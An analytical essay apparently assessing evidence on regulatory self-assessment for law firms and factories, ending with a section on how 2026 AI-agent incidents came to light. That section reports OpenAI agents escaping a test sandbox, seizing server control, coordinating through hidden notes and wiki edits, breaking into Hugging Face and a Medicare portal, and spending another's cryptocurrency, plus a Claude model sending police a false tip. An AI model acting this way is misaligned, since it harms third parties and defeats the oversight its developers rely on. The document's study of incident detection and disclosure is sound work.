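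The comparison with firms that had never incorporated is also some evidence against the simplest selection explanation, that unusually careful firms incorporated and would have had few complaints anyway. If complaints at the self-assessed practices fell by two-thirds and ended up at one-third of the rate at the other firms, they must have started at about the same rate as those firms. In the invented example, complaints would fall from 9 to 3 at the self-assessed practices, compared with about 9 at the others. This inference is rough because it assumes that the "before" rate and the other firms' rate are comparable.

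The effect would have been too small to stand out in the state's overall figures. The annual total stayed between 2,653 and 2,806 from 2002–03 to 2007–08, according to the commissioner's annual reports and Lawyers Weekly's *Complaints drop but duties rise*. The Office of the Legal Services Commissioner estimated that incorporated practices made up about 18% of firms in mid-2007. If they had accounted for a similar share of complaints, a two-thirds fall in their complaints would have reduced the total by about 12%, spread over several years. The number of lawyers was also growing, which would have hidden much of that reduction.

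### Other ways to get a fall

Incorporated practices may have done a different mix of work from other firms, and complaints about some kinds of work may have been falling faster than others. Conveyancing, the legal work of buying and selling property, accounted for 12.2% of complaints in 2004–05 and about 9% a year later. Personal injury fell from 12% in 2005–06 to 9.6% the following year, which the commissioner's office thought might be due to new laws that had reduced the number of such cases. A firm that mostly handled injury claims could have seen its complaints fall without changing anything. To rule this out, it would have to be compared with firms that did similar work, rather than with all other firms.

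Differences in firm size complicate the comparison with firms that had never incorporated. Sole practitioners made up 36% of the practices that Miller and Ward examined, but 84% of traditional firms. Lawyers in small firms tend to draw more complaints, so some of the gap between the two groups may reflect size rather than self-assessment. Sole practitioners probably made up more than 36% of incorporated practices in general, because Miller and Ward included only firms that had received a complaint, and firms with more lawyers are more likely to have received one. Size should matter less for the before-and-after result, which compares firms with their own past.

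Unequal observation periods can also make complaints appear to fall when they haven't. A firm that draws one complaint every two years would have three in the six years before its self-assessment and one in the two years after, an apparent fall of two-thirds. Parker and colleagues compared rates, and this firm's yearly rate would be the same in both periods. But rates from short periods are erratic, especially for small firms. A researcher who followed this firm for only one year afterwards would probably record either no complaints or a doubling of the rate.

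Regression to the mean is a less serious worry here than in many similar studies. If a regulator picks out firms that have just had a terrible year, most of them will do better the next year even without help, because part of the terrible year was bad luck. The New South Wales regulator instead sent the form to every incorporated practice, however many complaints it had. The problem would arise only if firms tended to incorporate after a run of complaints. Complaints may well make limited liability more attractive to an owner. But many firms said they incorporated for tax reasons, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Ethics a part of doing business for law firms*, and those reasons seem unlikely to become more pressing just after a bad year for complaints.

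A few lawyers could also have strongly affected the averages. The commissioner's office reported in 2006 that 50 lawyers, in a profession of 21,000, accounted for 8% of the more than 35,000 complaints it had ever received, or about 56 each. Some of these lawyers had since lost the right to practise, retired or moved abroad. If a few such lawyers worked at incorporated practices and left around the time of the self-assessment, the average would drop sharply even if complaints about the typical firm stayed the same. Comparing the typical firm before and after, or leaving out the firms with the most complaints, would show whether this had happened.

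Finally, two of the three authors worked for the regulator. Tahlia Gordon managed its research, and Steve Mark was the commissioner who had proposed self-assessment. Mark had also promoted incorporated practices in public. Lawyers Weekly's *More incorporated practices please* reports that he put their low level of complaints down partly to the tougher legal requirements on their directors. Christine Parker, the lead author, was an academic at the University of Melbourne, whose law school funded the work with a small grant. She was not a paid consultant to the regulator. Clients wrote the complaints, so the authors had little influence over the raw numbers. But researchers decide which years to count, which firms to leave out and which comparisons to report, and hoping for a particular result can easily lead them to favour it without meaning to.

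The other two New South Wales studies had similar ties. Miller and Ward worked with the commissioner's office, and Gordon co-wrote the 2012 survey, though its leader, the American law professor Susan Fortney, was unpaid. An outsider's reanalysis of the original complaint records would be more useful than another survey.

None of these other explanations seems able to account for a two-thirds fall by itself. The general decline is too slow, and regression to the mean would require firms to have happened to incorporate just when their complaints were unusually high. But some combination of them might account for much of the fall. So self-assessment, together with the regulator's letters, seems likely to have reduced complaints, but probably by less than two-thirds.

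### Why better ratings did not mean fewer complaints

If good management systems prevent complaints, firms with better systems should have fewer complaints. Miller and Ward found that practices that fell short on three or more of the ten objectives had 45% more complaints per solicitor than practices that rated themselves compliant on all ten. But Parker and colleagues, with a sample three times as large, found little sign of such a link.

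The earlier result deserves less weight, partly because Miller and Ward's sample contained only practices that had been the subject of a complaint. The commissioner's office described the sample as "slightly skewed", but the skew was larger than that. The 21 firms that rated themselves "compliant" averaged 0.47 complaints per solicitor per year, more than three times the statewide figure for all lawyers. The sample also excluded any firms whose excellent systems had allowed them to avoid complaints altogether. Complaints could also have caused the low ratings, since a director who has just dealt with several complaints about delay is likely to give the firm a low rating for delay.

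Parker and colleagues interpret the lack of a link between ratings and complaints as support for the idea that firms learned from assessing themselves. On this view, the rating reflects the director's standards as much as the firm's systems at the time. A strict director might rate the firm poorly, then fix the problems and have few complaints afterwards, while a complacent one might rate it highly and still learn something useful from the examples. The first rating also went out of date quickly, since many firms reported improvements within months.

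A sceptic can explain the same result just as easily. Perhaps the ratings were unrelated to complaints because self-assessment had no effect on complaints, which fell for some other reason at firms with good and bad ratings alike.

The two accounts predict different results for firms that had little to fix. If learning reduced complaints, we might expect a smaller fall at the 62% of practices that rated themselves compliant at the first attempt than at those that found problems. An equal fall would be some evidence for the sceptic's account.

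A firm that rated itself compliant at the first attempt may still have changed its systems, because a director could notice a gap, close it the same afternoon and then truthfully tick "compliant". Something like this must have been common. In Fortney and Gordon's survey 71% of firms revised their systems, and if 62% of those firms had also passed at the first attempt, at least 33% must have done both. This calculation is rough because the two figures come from different samples, but it suggests that the first rating was a poor measure of how much a firm had learned.

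A better measure would be what the firms reported changing. A researcher could check whether firms that reported more changes had a larger fall in complaints. Another test would be to look at complaints about matters the form didn't cover. These are hard to find because the regulator built the form around the things clients complain about, but advertising by personal injury lawyers is one candidate, since none of the ten objectives deals with it. New South Wales restricted this advertising from 2003, and the commissioner's office received or started 101 cases about possible breaches in 2005–06 and 63 the next year. If such cases had also fallen by two-thirds after self-assessment, something other than the form would probably have been responsible. If they had stayed level while complaints about delay and communication fell, the learning account would look much stronger.

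### More complaints at incorporated practices in Victoria

The most awkward evidence comes from the neighbouring state of Victoria. *Characteristics of Lawyers Who Are Subject to Complaints and Misconduct Findings* (Sklar, Taouk and colleagues, 2019) covers 20,090 lawyers registered there between July 2005 and June 2015. It excludes barristers, whom clients cannot instruct directly, and lawyers under 26 or over 65. Over those ten years, the state's regulator received 15,887 complaints about 4,180 of the lawyers studied.

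The researchers recorded whether each lawyer received a complaint in each year. They estimated how the odds of a complaint varied with a lawyer's sex, age, location, authority to handle clients' money, and size and type of practice, holding the other factors constant. Lawyers at incorporated practices had 37% higher odds of a complaint than lawyers at traditional firms (odds ratio 1.37, 95% confidence interval 1.27 to 1.47). If 5% of lawyers at traditional firms received a complaint in a given year, this odds ratio would mean that about 6.7% of lawyers at incorporated practices did.

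Sklar and colleagues suggest moral hazard as the reason. Partners who share liability have a reason to monitor one another, while company directors have less to lose personally and may take less care. The Victorian data can't show whether this explanation is right.

In New South Wales, self-assessed practices had a third of the complaint rate of other firms, while in Victoria incorporated practices did worse than other firms. The Victorian result does not refute the claim that self-assessment reduced complaints, because Sklar and colleagues compared different lawyers with one another, not the same firms before and after a self-assessment. Suppose (these numbers are also invented) that the Victorian firms that chose to incorporate had 14 complaints per 100 lawyers, that self-assessment halved this to 7, and that traditional firms had 5. Incorporated practices would still look worse than traditional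 firms even though self-assessment had worked very well.

Firms that incorporate may well differ from other firms in ways the data did not capture. The regulator's records did not include each lawyer's hours or area of law, and more than half of the issues in the complaints concerned family law, property, or wills and estates. If incorporated practices did more of this work, they would attract more complaints for that reason alone. Their size may matter too. *Evaluating the next generation of law firm* describes most Australian incorporated practices as sole practitioners or "micro-firms". Sklar and colleagues grouped together all practices with one to ten lawyers, so their adjustment for size could not separate a sole practitioner from a firm of ten. That might make incorporated practices look better or worse, because many traditional firms are tiny as well.

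It is also unclear how many Victorian practices assessed themselves. Sklar and colleagues describe a duty to maintain appropriate management systems, backed by audit checks and compliance reporting, but don't mention a form that every practice had to complete. The Office of the Legal Services Commissioner in New South Wales wrote in its 2006–07 report that the other states had adopted its self-assessment process, and Lawyers Weekly said regulators elsewhere had agreed to adopt it. But a regulator could agree to this without sending every firm a form and following up on the replies. The form is now voluntary in Victoria.

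If few Victorian practices assessed themselves, the result fits the New South Wales evidence fairly well. It would suggest that a legal duty to have good systems doesn't keep complaints below those of other firms when nobody makes each firm assess itself. If most did, the result is harder to reconcile with self-assessment having a large effect. The Victorian practices would need to have started out far more prone to complaints than other firms, whereas those in New South Wales seem to have started out about level with other firms.

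In either case, the Victorian study is a reason to give less weight to the finding that self-assessed practices had only a third as many complaints as other firms. Both compare different firms, and Sklar and colleagues show that such a comparison can give the opposite result in a similar state with similar laws. The fall in complaints after firms assessed themselves is less open to this criticism, and the case for self-assessment now depends mostly on that fall.

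### Complaints after 2015

New South Wales dropped the duty to maintain appropriate management systems in July 2015, which ought to provide another test. If self-assessment had been keeping complaints low, they should have risen once new firms no longer had to assess themselves.

Complaints across the state did not rise dramatically. The commissioner's office received 2,960 in 2023–24, about 12% more than the 2,653 it received in 2007–08. If 30% of lawyers had worked at self-assessed practices with a third of the usual complaint rate, and that rate had then risen to the usual level, total complaints would have gone up by 25%, even with no growth in the profession.

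But the learning account does not predict that the advantage would disappear. A firm that had learned to return its clients' calls would presumably keep returning them after the law changed. Only firms founded later would have missed self-assessment, so any rise in complaints would be slow. The new law also changed other rules on the same day. Sklar and colleagues mention that lawyers now had to give clients a specific price early on, whereas before they could give a range. Costs had been the most common subject of complaints in New South Wales, at nearly 24% in 2006–07, so this change might have reduced complaints while the end of self-assessment increased them.

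A better test would compare practices that incorporated in the year before July 2015 with those that incorporated in the year after. Both groups would have spent nearly all their time under the new rules, and they would probably be similar in size and type of work. But only the earlier group would have had to assess itself, assuming the regulator kept sending out the form until the rules changed. If that group had clearly fewer complaints over the following years, the difference would be hard to explain by anything other than self-assessment. The commissioner's office should have the records to make this comparison, but nobody appears to have published one.

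## Results in other jurisdictions and industries

Regulators in Colorado, Illinois and parts of Canada took the idea of self-assessment from Australia, usually under the name "proactive management-based regulation". None of them appears to have published a comparison of complaints before and after, or between lawyers who took part and lawyers who didn't, which would help show whether the fall in complaints in New South Wales can be repeated. Pollution control and food safety offer better evidence, because researchers there had outcomes they could count, but their results are mixed.

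### Colorado, Illinois and Nova Scotia

Colorado has the lightest version. A committee of nearly fifty lawyers spent two years writing ten voluntary questionnaires, one for each principle of good practice. Each question comes with the relevant rule or an example of good practice, plus links to further reading. *Self-Assessment Program Aims to Enhance Lawyer Competency and Client Satisfaction* (White, 2017) explains that neither the regulator nor the company that hosts the survey sees anyone's answers. The regulator gets only anonymous totals, such as which questions attract the most traffic. *Keeping Lawyers’ Houses Clean* (Fortney, 2020) adds that a court rule bars using the answers in disciplinary cases.

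This secrecy probably helps lawyers be honest with themselves. But it also means the regulator can't check whether lawyers who found problems in their practice later had fewer complaints. The only results so far are comments from users, which Fortney describes as mostly positive.

In 2018 Illinois became the first American state to require some lawyers to complete a self-assessment. Its rule covers lawyers in private practice who have no malpractice insurance, about 12% of lawyers according to the *2025 Annual Report* (2025) of the state's regulator, the Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC). Every two years they must complete a free four-hour online course or lose their registration. Stanziola (2026) announced the latest edition in June, in *Available Now-PMBR (2026-2027) Self-Assessment Program*. An ARDC official explained that the rule targets this group because lawyers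 who apply for insurance have to answer questions about their procedures, such as how they screen for conflicts of interest, and uninsured lawyers never face those questions.

The Illinois programme is more like a course than the Australian form was. Lawyers work through scenarios and quizzes, then get a printout of their results and a list of resources. They don't have to rate their firm's systems for the regulator or report back on what they fixed. Individual answers are confidential, though the ARDC may publish totals, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Illinois Becomes First State to Adopt Proactive Management Based Regulation*.

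Most of the available figures concern attendance. The ARDC's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records that the rule applied to 7,186 lawyers in the first cycle, of whom 5,303 completed the course, 785 bought insurance instead and 350 did not comply. In the 2024–25 cycle, 71% of 6,961 lawyers completed the course, 14% bought insurance and 3% lost their registration for not complying. Getting more lawyers insured may be the rule's most useful effect, since a client can usually recover more from an insured lawyer, although some of these lawyers would have bought insurance anyway.

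Over 95% of the lawyers who gave feedback rated the course modules good or better, but grievances across the state rose by more than 18% in 2025 and have risen by 44% since 2020. The rise is only weak evidence against the programme. If uninsured lawyers accounted for 12% of grievances, a two-thirds fall among them would have reduced the total by only 8%, which would be hard to detect amid a 44% rise. The ARDC knows which lawyers had to take the course and which drew grievances, so it could compare uninsured lawyers with insured ones before and after 2018.

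Nova Scotia's programme is the closest to the original. Since August 2019 every law firm in the province, including sole practitioners, has had to complete an online self-assessment about every three years and submit it to the regulator. Staff then direct the firm to tools that might help with its weak areas. A longer workbook is optional and stays with the firm. The Nova Scotia Barristers' Society's *Self-Assessing your Law Firm (MSELP)* gives education as the programme's main goal.

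The Society first invited fifty firms to try the process. Fortney reports that every participant found some value in it, but only about half found it in the online form, while the other half got more from the follow-up meeting with staff. This suggests that a form without follow-up would lose much of the benefit, though the evidence is only the impressions of a small group. The pilot's final report also concluded that some firms would never assess themselves unless the rules required it.

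The Society expected results some time after August 2022, when the first round was due to end. It does not seem to have published any figures on complaints.

### British Columbia's random pilot

In 2018 the Law Society of British Columbia came close to running a proper experiment when it asked a random sample of about 10% of the province's firms to complete a self-assessment. Fortney reports that 267 firms, or 75% of those selected, did so. Most took less than two hours and said the exercise was useful. The Law Society then approved self-assessment for the whole profession and planned to add a third of firms each year from 2021 to 2023.

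Random selection would have dealt with most of the objections to the New South Wales study. The chosen firms should have resembled the others in size, type of work and past complaints, so any later difference in complaints would probably have been due to the self-assessment. The sample was also big enough to show a large effect. About 356 firms must have received the request. If one in ten normally drew a complaint each year (an invented figure), they would have had about 36 complaints a year, and a two-thirds fall would have left 12. The comparison would have to include the quarter of firms that never returned the form, since they may have been the careless ones, but the difference would still have been easy to detect.

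The pilot tested whether firms liked the exercise and understood the questions. This was reasonable to check before requiring a whole profession to complete the form, but it provides little evidence about the effect on clients. If the Law Society kept a list of the firms it selected, somebody could still compare how their clients fared with how clients of other firms did.

### One study cited many times

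Articles in favour of these programmes can make the evidence look broader than it is, because several may repeat a figure from the same study. White takes the main New South Wales figures from Fortney and Gordon's summary of the 2008 research. Terry (2016), in *The Power of Lawyer Regulators to Increase Client & Public Protection*, writes that the data, again mainly from New South Wales, suggest proactive steps "could dramatically reduce client complaints". White and Terry are both open about their source.

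Terry's proposal is also much weaker than the scheme that produced the figure. It would add two questions and a link to online resources to American lawyers' annual dues form. This might be worth doing, since it would cost almost nothing, but there is little reason to expect two questions to have the same effect as a full self-assessment backed by a regulator.

In 2019 the Conference of Chief Justices and the American Bar Association both encouraged state courts to study programmes of this kind. Their support shows that senior lawyers found the Australian result persuasive, but it is not evidence that the result would recur.

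### What English solicitors thought they knew

England's Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has studied the narrower question of whether lawyers can judge their own knowledge. For its *Professional Obligations Thematic review*, published on 13 December 2024, it used a compulsory survey to ask 250 randomly selected solicitors, 190 of them compliance officers, to rate their knowledge in five areas. SRA staff also visited 20 other firms, chosen at random within each size group. At each firm they questioned the person responsible for compliance and one fee earner, meaning someone whose work the firm bills to clients.

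| Area | Survey: "knowledgeable" or "very knowledgeable" | Question at the visits | Compliance officers who could answer | Fee earners who could answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting misconduct | 96% | How do you make a report? | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Keeping up competence | 94% | What does the duty involve? | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Publishing prices and complaints information | 92% | Do the rules cover your firm? | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

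Self-assessment was no more reliable for money laundering. In the survey, 97% of respondents called themselves knowledgeable or very knowledgeable, but seven of the 20 compliance officers wrongly believed that the money laundering regulations covered their firm.

The survey went mostly to compliance officers, so their column is the fairer comparison. The SRA acknowledges that 20 is a small sample. If seven out of 20 could describe the competence duty, the true share among all compliance officers could plausibly be from about 15% to 60%, which is still far below 94%.

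These results call for caution because different people answered the survey and the test questions, and the survey asked specifically about knowledge of the SRA's own resources. Some of the test questions were about the SRA's services, such as a telephone line for reporting concerns, which a good solicitor might never need. The review suggests that many solicitors overrate their regulatory knowledge, but does not show that this harmed their clients.

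This fits the finding in New South Wales that a firm's self-rating did little to predict complaints against it. It doesn't count against the idea that firms learn by assessing themselves, because the survey only asked solicitors for a rating and did not require them to compare their firm's practices with each objective on a list.

The visits also showed that paperwork can be weak evidence of compliance. All 20 firms had compliance systems, and all 20 fee earners could produce a training record, but seven of the records fell short of what the SRA expects. One firm had received a positive review from an outside accreditor that had looked at its adherence to the SRA's requirements, yet the SRA found that the firm knew little about the SRA's guidance.

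Fear of punishment seems to have mattered to many of these lawyers. Fewer than half of the responses about the benefits and risks of compliance mentioned consumers or the reputation of the profession. One fee earner said, "The threat of being struck off is the stick which drives compliance."

### Pollution plans in fourteen states

The strongest evidence for management-based regulation comes from factories. By the end of the 1990s, 14 American states had planning laws like the Massachusetts act on toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country, using those in states without such laws as a comparison group.

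Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to take steps to create less pollution in the first place. The difference was roughly 30%, but about six years after a state adopted its law, Bennear could no longer detect an effect.

These laws worked surprisingly well, given that Massachusetts does not make plants carry out their plans. Plants may have carried them out anyway because using fewer chemicals saved money. This would also explain why the effect faded, since a plant can find its cheapest savings only once. The effect may also have faded because plants in other states gradually caught up.

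Managers also had outside reasons to take planning seriously. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) recounts that Massachusetts industry accepted the planning law to avoid the outright bans on many chemicals that an environmental group seemed likely to win. A federal law already required plants to report their toxic releases to a public inventory. When the first reports came out, some managers were shocked to find their company at or near the top of the list of polluters.

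Plants write these reports themselves, which weakens the evidence. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found that state pollution-prevention programmes affected releases. But where a programme improved monitoring, reported releases could go up or down, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. Some of a reported fall may therefore come from optimistic reporting. The complaint figures from New South Wales are better in this respect because they came from clients.

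### Hazard plans in meat plants

Food safety plans are the other success that supporters often mention. Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett as evidence that such plans reduced foodborne illness. But that study was about the rule for fruit juice, and the record for meat and poultry is more complicated.

The American meat and poultry rules took effect in large plants in January 1998, in small plants a year later and in very small ones in 2000. Before then, about 20% of the chicken carcasses that the Department of Agriculture sampled carried *Salmonella*. By 2000 its routine tests found the bacteria in about 9%. In ground beef the share fell from 7.5% to around 1% by 2005. But there was no group of exempt plants for comparison, and the department introduced limits on *Salmonella* at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the plans. The mix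 of plants tested also varied from year to year, because the department designed the tests to check individual plants.

The improvement in chicken did not last either. By 2005 the share with *Salmonella* was back to about 16%. The department then began testing more often at plants with poor results, and in 2008 it started naming the worst ones publicly. That year the share was about 7%. The plants had hazard plans throughout this period, so the second fall was probably due more to outside pressure than to the plans.

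Contamination of ground beef kept falling after a federal appeals court ruled in December 2001 that the department could not shut down a Texas beef plant just because it had failed its *Salmonella* tests. The threat of closure therefore can't have been the only thing that mattered, and weaker sanctions may not explain the earlier rise.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Responsible Care is the best-known failure. The American chemical industry's trade association created it in the late 1980s, a few years after an accident at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. As Coglianese and Nash describe it, every member had to assess its accident risks, write an emergency response plan, train its employees and explain the risks to people living nearby. Members chose their own technology and did not have to reach any set level of performance. On paper, these requirements were quite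 similar to those Congress later imposed on chemical plants.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the same federal inventory as Bennear, and adjusted for plant size, type of production and the toxicity of the chemicals. Members improved no faster than non-members and, if anything, more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, compared similar plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxic air pollution by about 16%.

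King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. Nobody outside the companies had to verify what members did, and the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply. A company with a poor record could therefore benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for improvements.

Emissions figures don't measure accident prevention or the trust of local communities, which were Responsible Care's main aims. Its members were also mostly large, conspicuous companies, which may already have made the easy cuts. But if the planning had changed how managers thought about hazards in general, we would expect at least some improvement in emissions, and neither study found any.

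### What separates the better results from the worse

| Programme | Who must take part | Outside check | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Incorporated practices | Regulator read the forms and audited a few firms | Complaints fell by two-thirds |
| Nova Scotia | All law firms | Regulator receives the forms and follows up | None published |
| Illinois | Uninsured private practitioners | Regulator checks completion only | None published |
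| Colorado | Nobody | None | None published |
| State pollution plans | Plants using toxic chemicals | In Massachusetts, a certified planner | Releases fell by roughly 30% more, for about six years |
| Meat and poultry plans | Meat and poultry plants | Inspectors and *Salmonella* tests | Large fall; partly reversed in chicken |
| Responsible Care | Trade association members | None at first | No better than non-members |

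The most informative comparison is between the state pollution laws and Responsible Care, because researchers measured both with the same inventory over roughly the same years. The laws applied to good and bad plants alike, while companies could join Responsible Care for appearances. The comparison suggests that a legal mandate matters a lot. But it is only one comparison, and the programmes differed in other ways, particularly in that the state laws specifically covered toxic chemicals and so made managers study what the inventory measured.

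Sanctions for ignoring the plan seem to have mattered little in Massachusetts, where the remedy often paid for itself. Regulators elsewhere may well need such sanctions. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, warn regulators to consider whether they can use audits and field inspections to enforce rules that require management systems. They also note that these rules usually operate alongside others aimed at particular sources of risk.

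The pollution benefit at the factories wore off after six years, and the benefit in New South Wales may have worn off too. Parker and colleagues could follow even the earliest firms for only about four years after their first self-assessment, so their study could not have shown this.

Making firms repeat the exercise might help. Coglianese and Crum suggest that regulators may need to require continual updates to stop risk management from decaying, and both Illinois and Nova Scotia ask lawyers to repeat the process every few years. But a second round might achieve less than the first, because firms will already have fixed the obvious problems and will know which answers the regulator likes. Many firms in Nova Scotia should by now have completed two rounds, so the regulator there could compare the effects of the first and second.

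## What complaints measure and what AI developers have in their place

Even if self-assessment caused most of the fall in complaints in New South Wales, lawyers' behavior there may not have improved much. The best evidence on how often a complaint reflects real wrongdoing comes from Victoria.

### What became of complaints in Victoria

Sklar and colleagues sorted complaints in Victoria by subject and tracked their outcomes. Costs made up 36% of the issues people raised, competence and diligence 22%, and ethical matters, such as breaching confidentiality or disobeying a court order, 21%. The regulator dismissed three-quarters of the issues it closed and resolved another 17% without a misconduct finding, and only 7% ended in one.

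The chance of a misconduct finding depended heavily on who had complained:

| Who complained | Share of complaints | Share that ended in a misconduct finding | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients and the public | 91% | 5% | 720 |
| Other lawyers | 7% | 7% | 80 |
| The regulator | 2% | 50% | 160 |

The last column applies these percentages to all 15,887 complaints. On this estimate, the regulator's own cases were one in fifty complaints but led to about one in six of the misconduct findings, so a good deal of proven misconduct reached the regulator without a client complaining. The high success rate of these cases is not very surprising, because a regulator presumably starts a case only when it already has some evidence, for example from its close monitoring of the accounts that hold clients' money.

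Many of the other complaints may have been justified. Sklar and colleagues point out that misconduct can be hard to prove, since what looks like an error to one lawyer may look like clever tactics to another. They also think that many more clients have grievances than complain, and that elderly, poor and minority clients may be especially unlikely to complain.

### How complaints can fall while misconduct continues

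Clients can see a bill, a delay or an unanswered call, but they usually can't tell whether their lawyer negotiated a contract well or forgot to ask a witness an important question. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has another gap, because clients rarely notice when a lawyer breaches a duty to the court. Sometimes the client even benefits. If a solicitor hides a damaging document from the other side and wins the case, the client has no reason to complain, and the people who do have a reason may never find out.

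Suppose a group of law firms draws 90 complaints a year (all numbers here are invented). Sixty are about surprise bills or weeks of silence, and 30 are about serious misconduct. The firms also mislead a court ten times a year, but nobody complains about that. After assessing themselves, the firms start to quote prices in writing, return calls within a day and send angry clients to a different solicitor in the firm. Complaints about bills and silence fall from 60 to 10. Of the other 30 clients, ten now like their lawyer better or accept an apology from the firm, so only 20 write to the regulator. Total complaints have fallen by two-thirds, from 90 to 30, but the firms commit as much serious misconduct as before.

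There is no evidence that this happened in New South Wales. But the complaint figures would look the same if it had, and the self-assessment form gave firms plenty of help with bills and phone calls.

Such a fall would still have some value. Lawyers have a professional duty to explain their costs, so a surprise bill can be a breach, and a client who waits months for a reply has been harmed. For problems like these, complaints are quite a direct measure of what the regulator cares about. They are a much worse measure of dishonesty towards courts, or of bad advice that the client never recognises as bad.

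### Whether complaints and misconduct go together

The best reply to this worry also comes from the Victorian data. Sklar and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the complaints that ended in a misconduct finding, and the risk factors were mostly the same. Men, older lawyers and lawyers with authority over clients' money had higher odds of both a complaint and a finding. Working outside a city was the only factor associated with complaints but not with findings. Compared with lawyers in large firms, lawyers in small ones had 3.4 times the odds of a complaint and 13 times the odds of a complaint that led to a finding. Sklar and colleagues conclude from the similarity between the two analyses that unfounded complaints did not materially distort their results.

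This is some evidence that complaints track misconduct, but it has two weaknesses. First, misconduct findings come out of complaints, so a breach that nobody reports is missing from both sets of figures, and the similarity between them is no evidence about hidden misconduct. Second, a pattern that holds across different lawyers may not hold for the same firm over time. Careless lawyers might draw more complaints than careful ones, but a course in client relations could still cut their complaints without making them any more careful.

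A more direct test would count misconduct findings at New South Wales firms before and after they assessed themselves. Nobody appears to have done this. If about one in fourteen complaints leads to a finding, as the Victorian figures suggest, such a study would need roughly fourteen times as many firms, or years, to be as precise as a study of complaints.

So fewer complaints probably meant less misconduct of the kinds clients can see, but whether they meant less of other kinds is largely untested.

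### What could take the place of complaints

Frontier developers have millions of customers, and many of them complain, but mostly about things like wrong answers and subscription charges. The severe risks that a safety framework addresses could fall on people who have never used the company's products and wouldn't know whom to blame. A regulator would therefore need some other measure of whether the framework laws were working. The obvious candidates are incident reports, outside evaluations, and reports from staff who think something is wrong.

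The events of 2026 allow a rough test of all three. In a series of cases, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into or misused other organisations' systems. How each case came to light is good evidence of how far anyone could trust a count of them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious case began with tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The agents were supposed to be sealed off from the internet and from one another. In its technical report, OpenAI traces the trouble to May 8, when an agent with an impossible task tried to get online through a server that supplied the agents with software. Within days, agents were using the same server to leave each other notes. By May 26 some had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed some of this activity. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on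 call decided they didn't need to stop the test. On July 5, after the server crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and made some repairs, and the hacking tests resumed two days later.

Between July 11 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, but still didn't know whose agents they were when it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The agents were OpenAI's, but the company began to find this out only on July 19, after an alert about what agents were doing to its own systems. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and linked the agents to the break-in. OpenAI (2026) announced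 this on July 21.

OpenAI's staff had thus seen warning signs at least three times before the break-in, but the company says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the message board meant. If a regulator had asked OpenAI at the end of June how many serious incidents it had had that year, the company might well have answered, in good faith, that it had had none.

### The wiki, the Medicare portal and Anthropic's cases

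Outsiders also exposed the next case, in which OpenAI's agents made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki from mid-May, apparently to communicate with one another. A group of researchers documented the edits, and Reuters reported them in early September. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI had known for weeks and had decided not to publish the case because it resembled others it had already shared. More sites soon turned up. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes ten, found by six independent investigators, and compares the agents' activity there to spam rather than hacking. Fortune (2026) linked some of the activity to Vanderbilt University, whose public statistics page recorded tens of thousands of visits by agents to a single news address.

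These outsiders could find the posts because the agents had left them in public, but they could not discover the Australian case that way. A research model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on June 18, and OpenAI told the government agency that runs it on September 10, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the public learned of it from the prime minister two weeks later. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that the agent had opened non-public files as well as public ones, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records.

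By then OpenAI had started to publish cases itself. On September 16 it released six, along with a disclosure framework. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News). A month later the list had grown to 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most had occurred in May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, on June 26, a model found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to make a payment, although its written reasoning included the question of whether it had permission. OpenAI discovered this in September.

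Anthropic made its first disclosure on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, quite possibly because it had learned from the Hugging Face case what to look for. By September 9 it had reported four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. On October 9 the company also disclosed unintended actions its models had taken on real websites. In July, for example, a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

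| Incident | Who detected it | Who made it public | Delay before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 3 days, or 8 for OpenAI's role |
| Posts on the German wiki | OpenAI, and separately outside researchers | The researchers and Reuters | Over three months |
| Medicare portal | Apparently OpenAI | The Australian prime minister | 14 weeks |
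| Cryptocurrency payment | OpenAI | OpenAI | About 15 weeks |
| False tip to police | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic | Over two months |

The break-in at Hugging Face became public fastest, and it was the only case where the victim noticed. When it was up to the developer to find and report an incident, the public didn't learn of it for months. In Victoria, by contrast, 91% of complaints came from clients and the public, so lawyers had little control over what reached the regulator.

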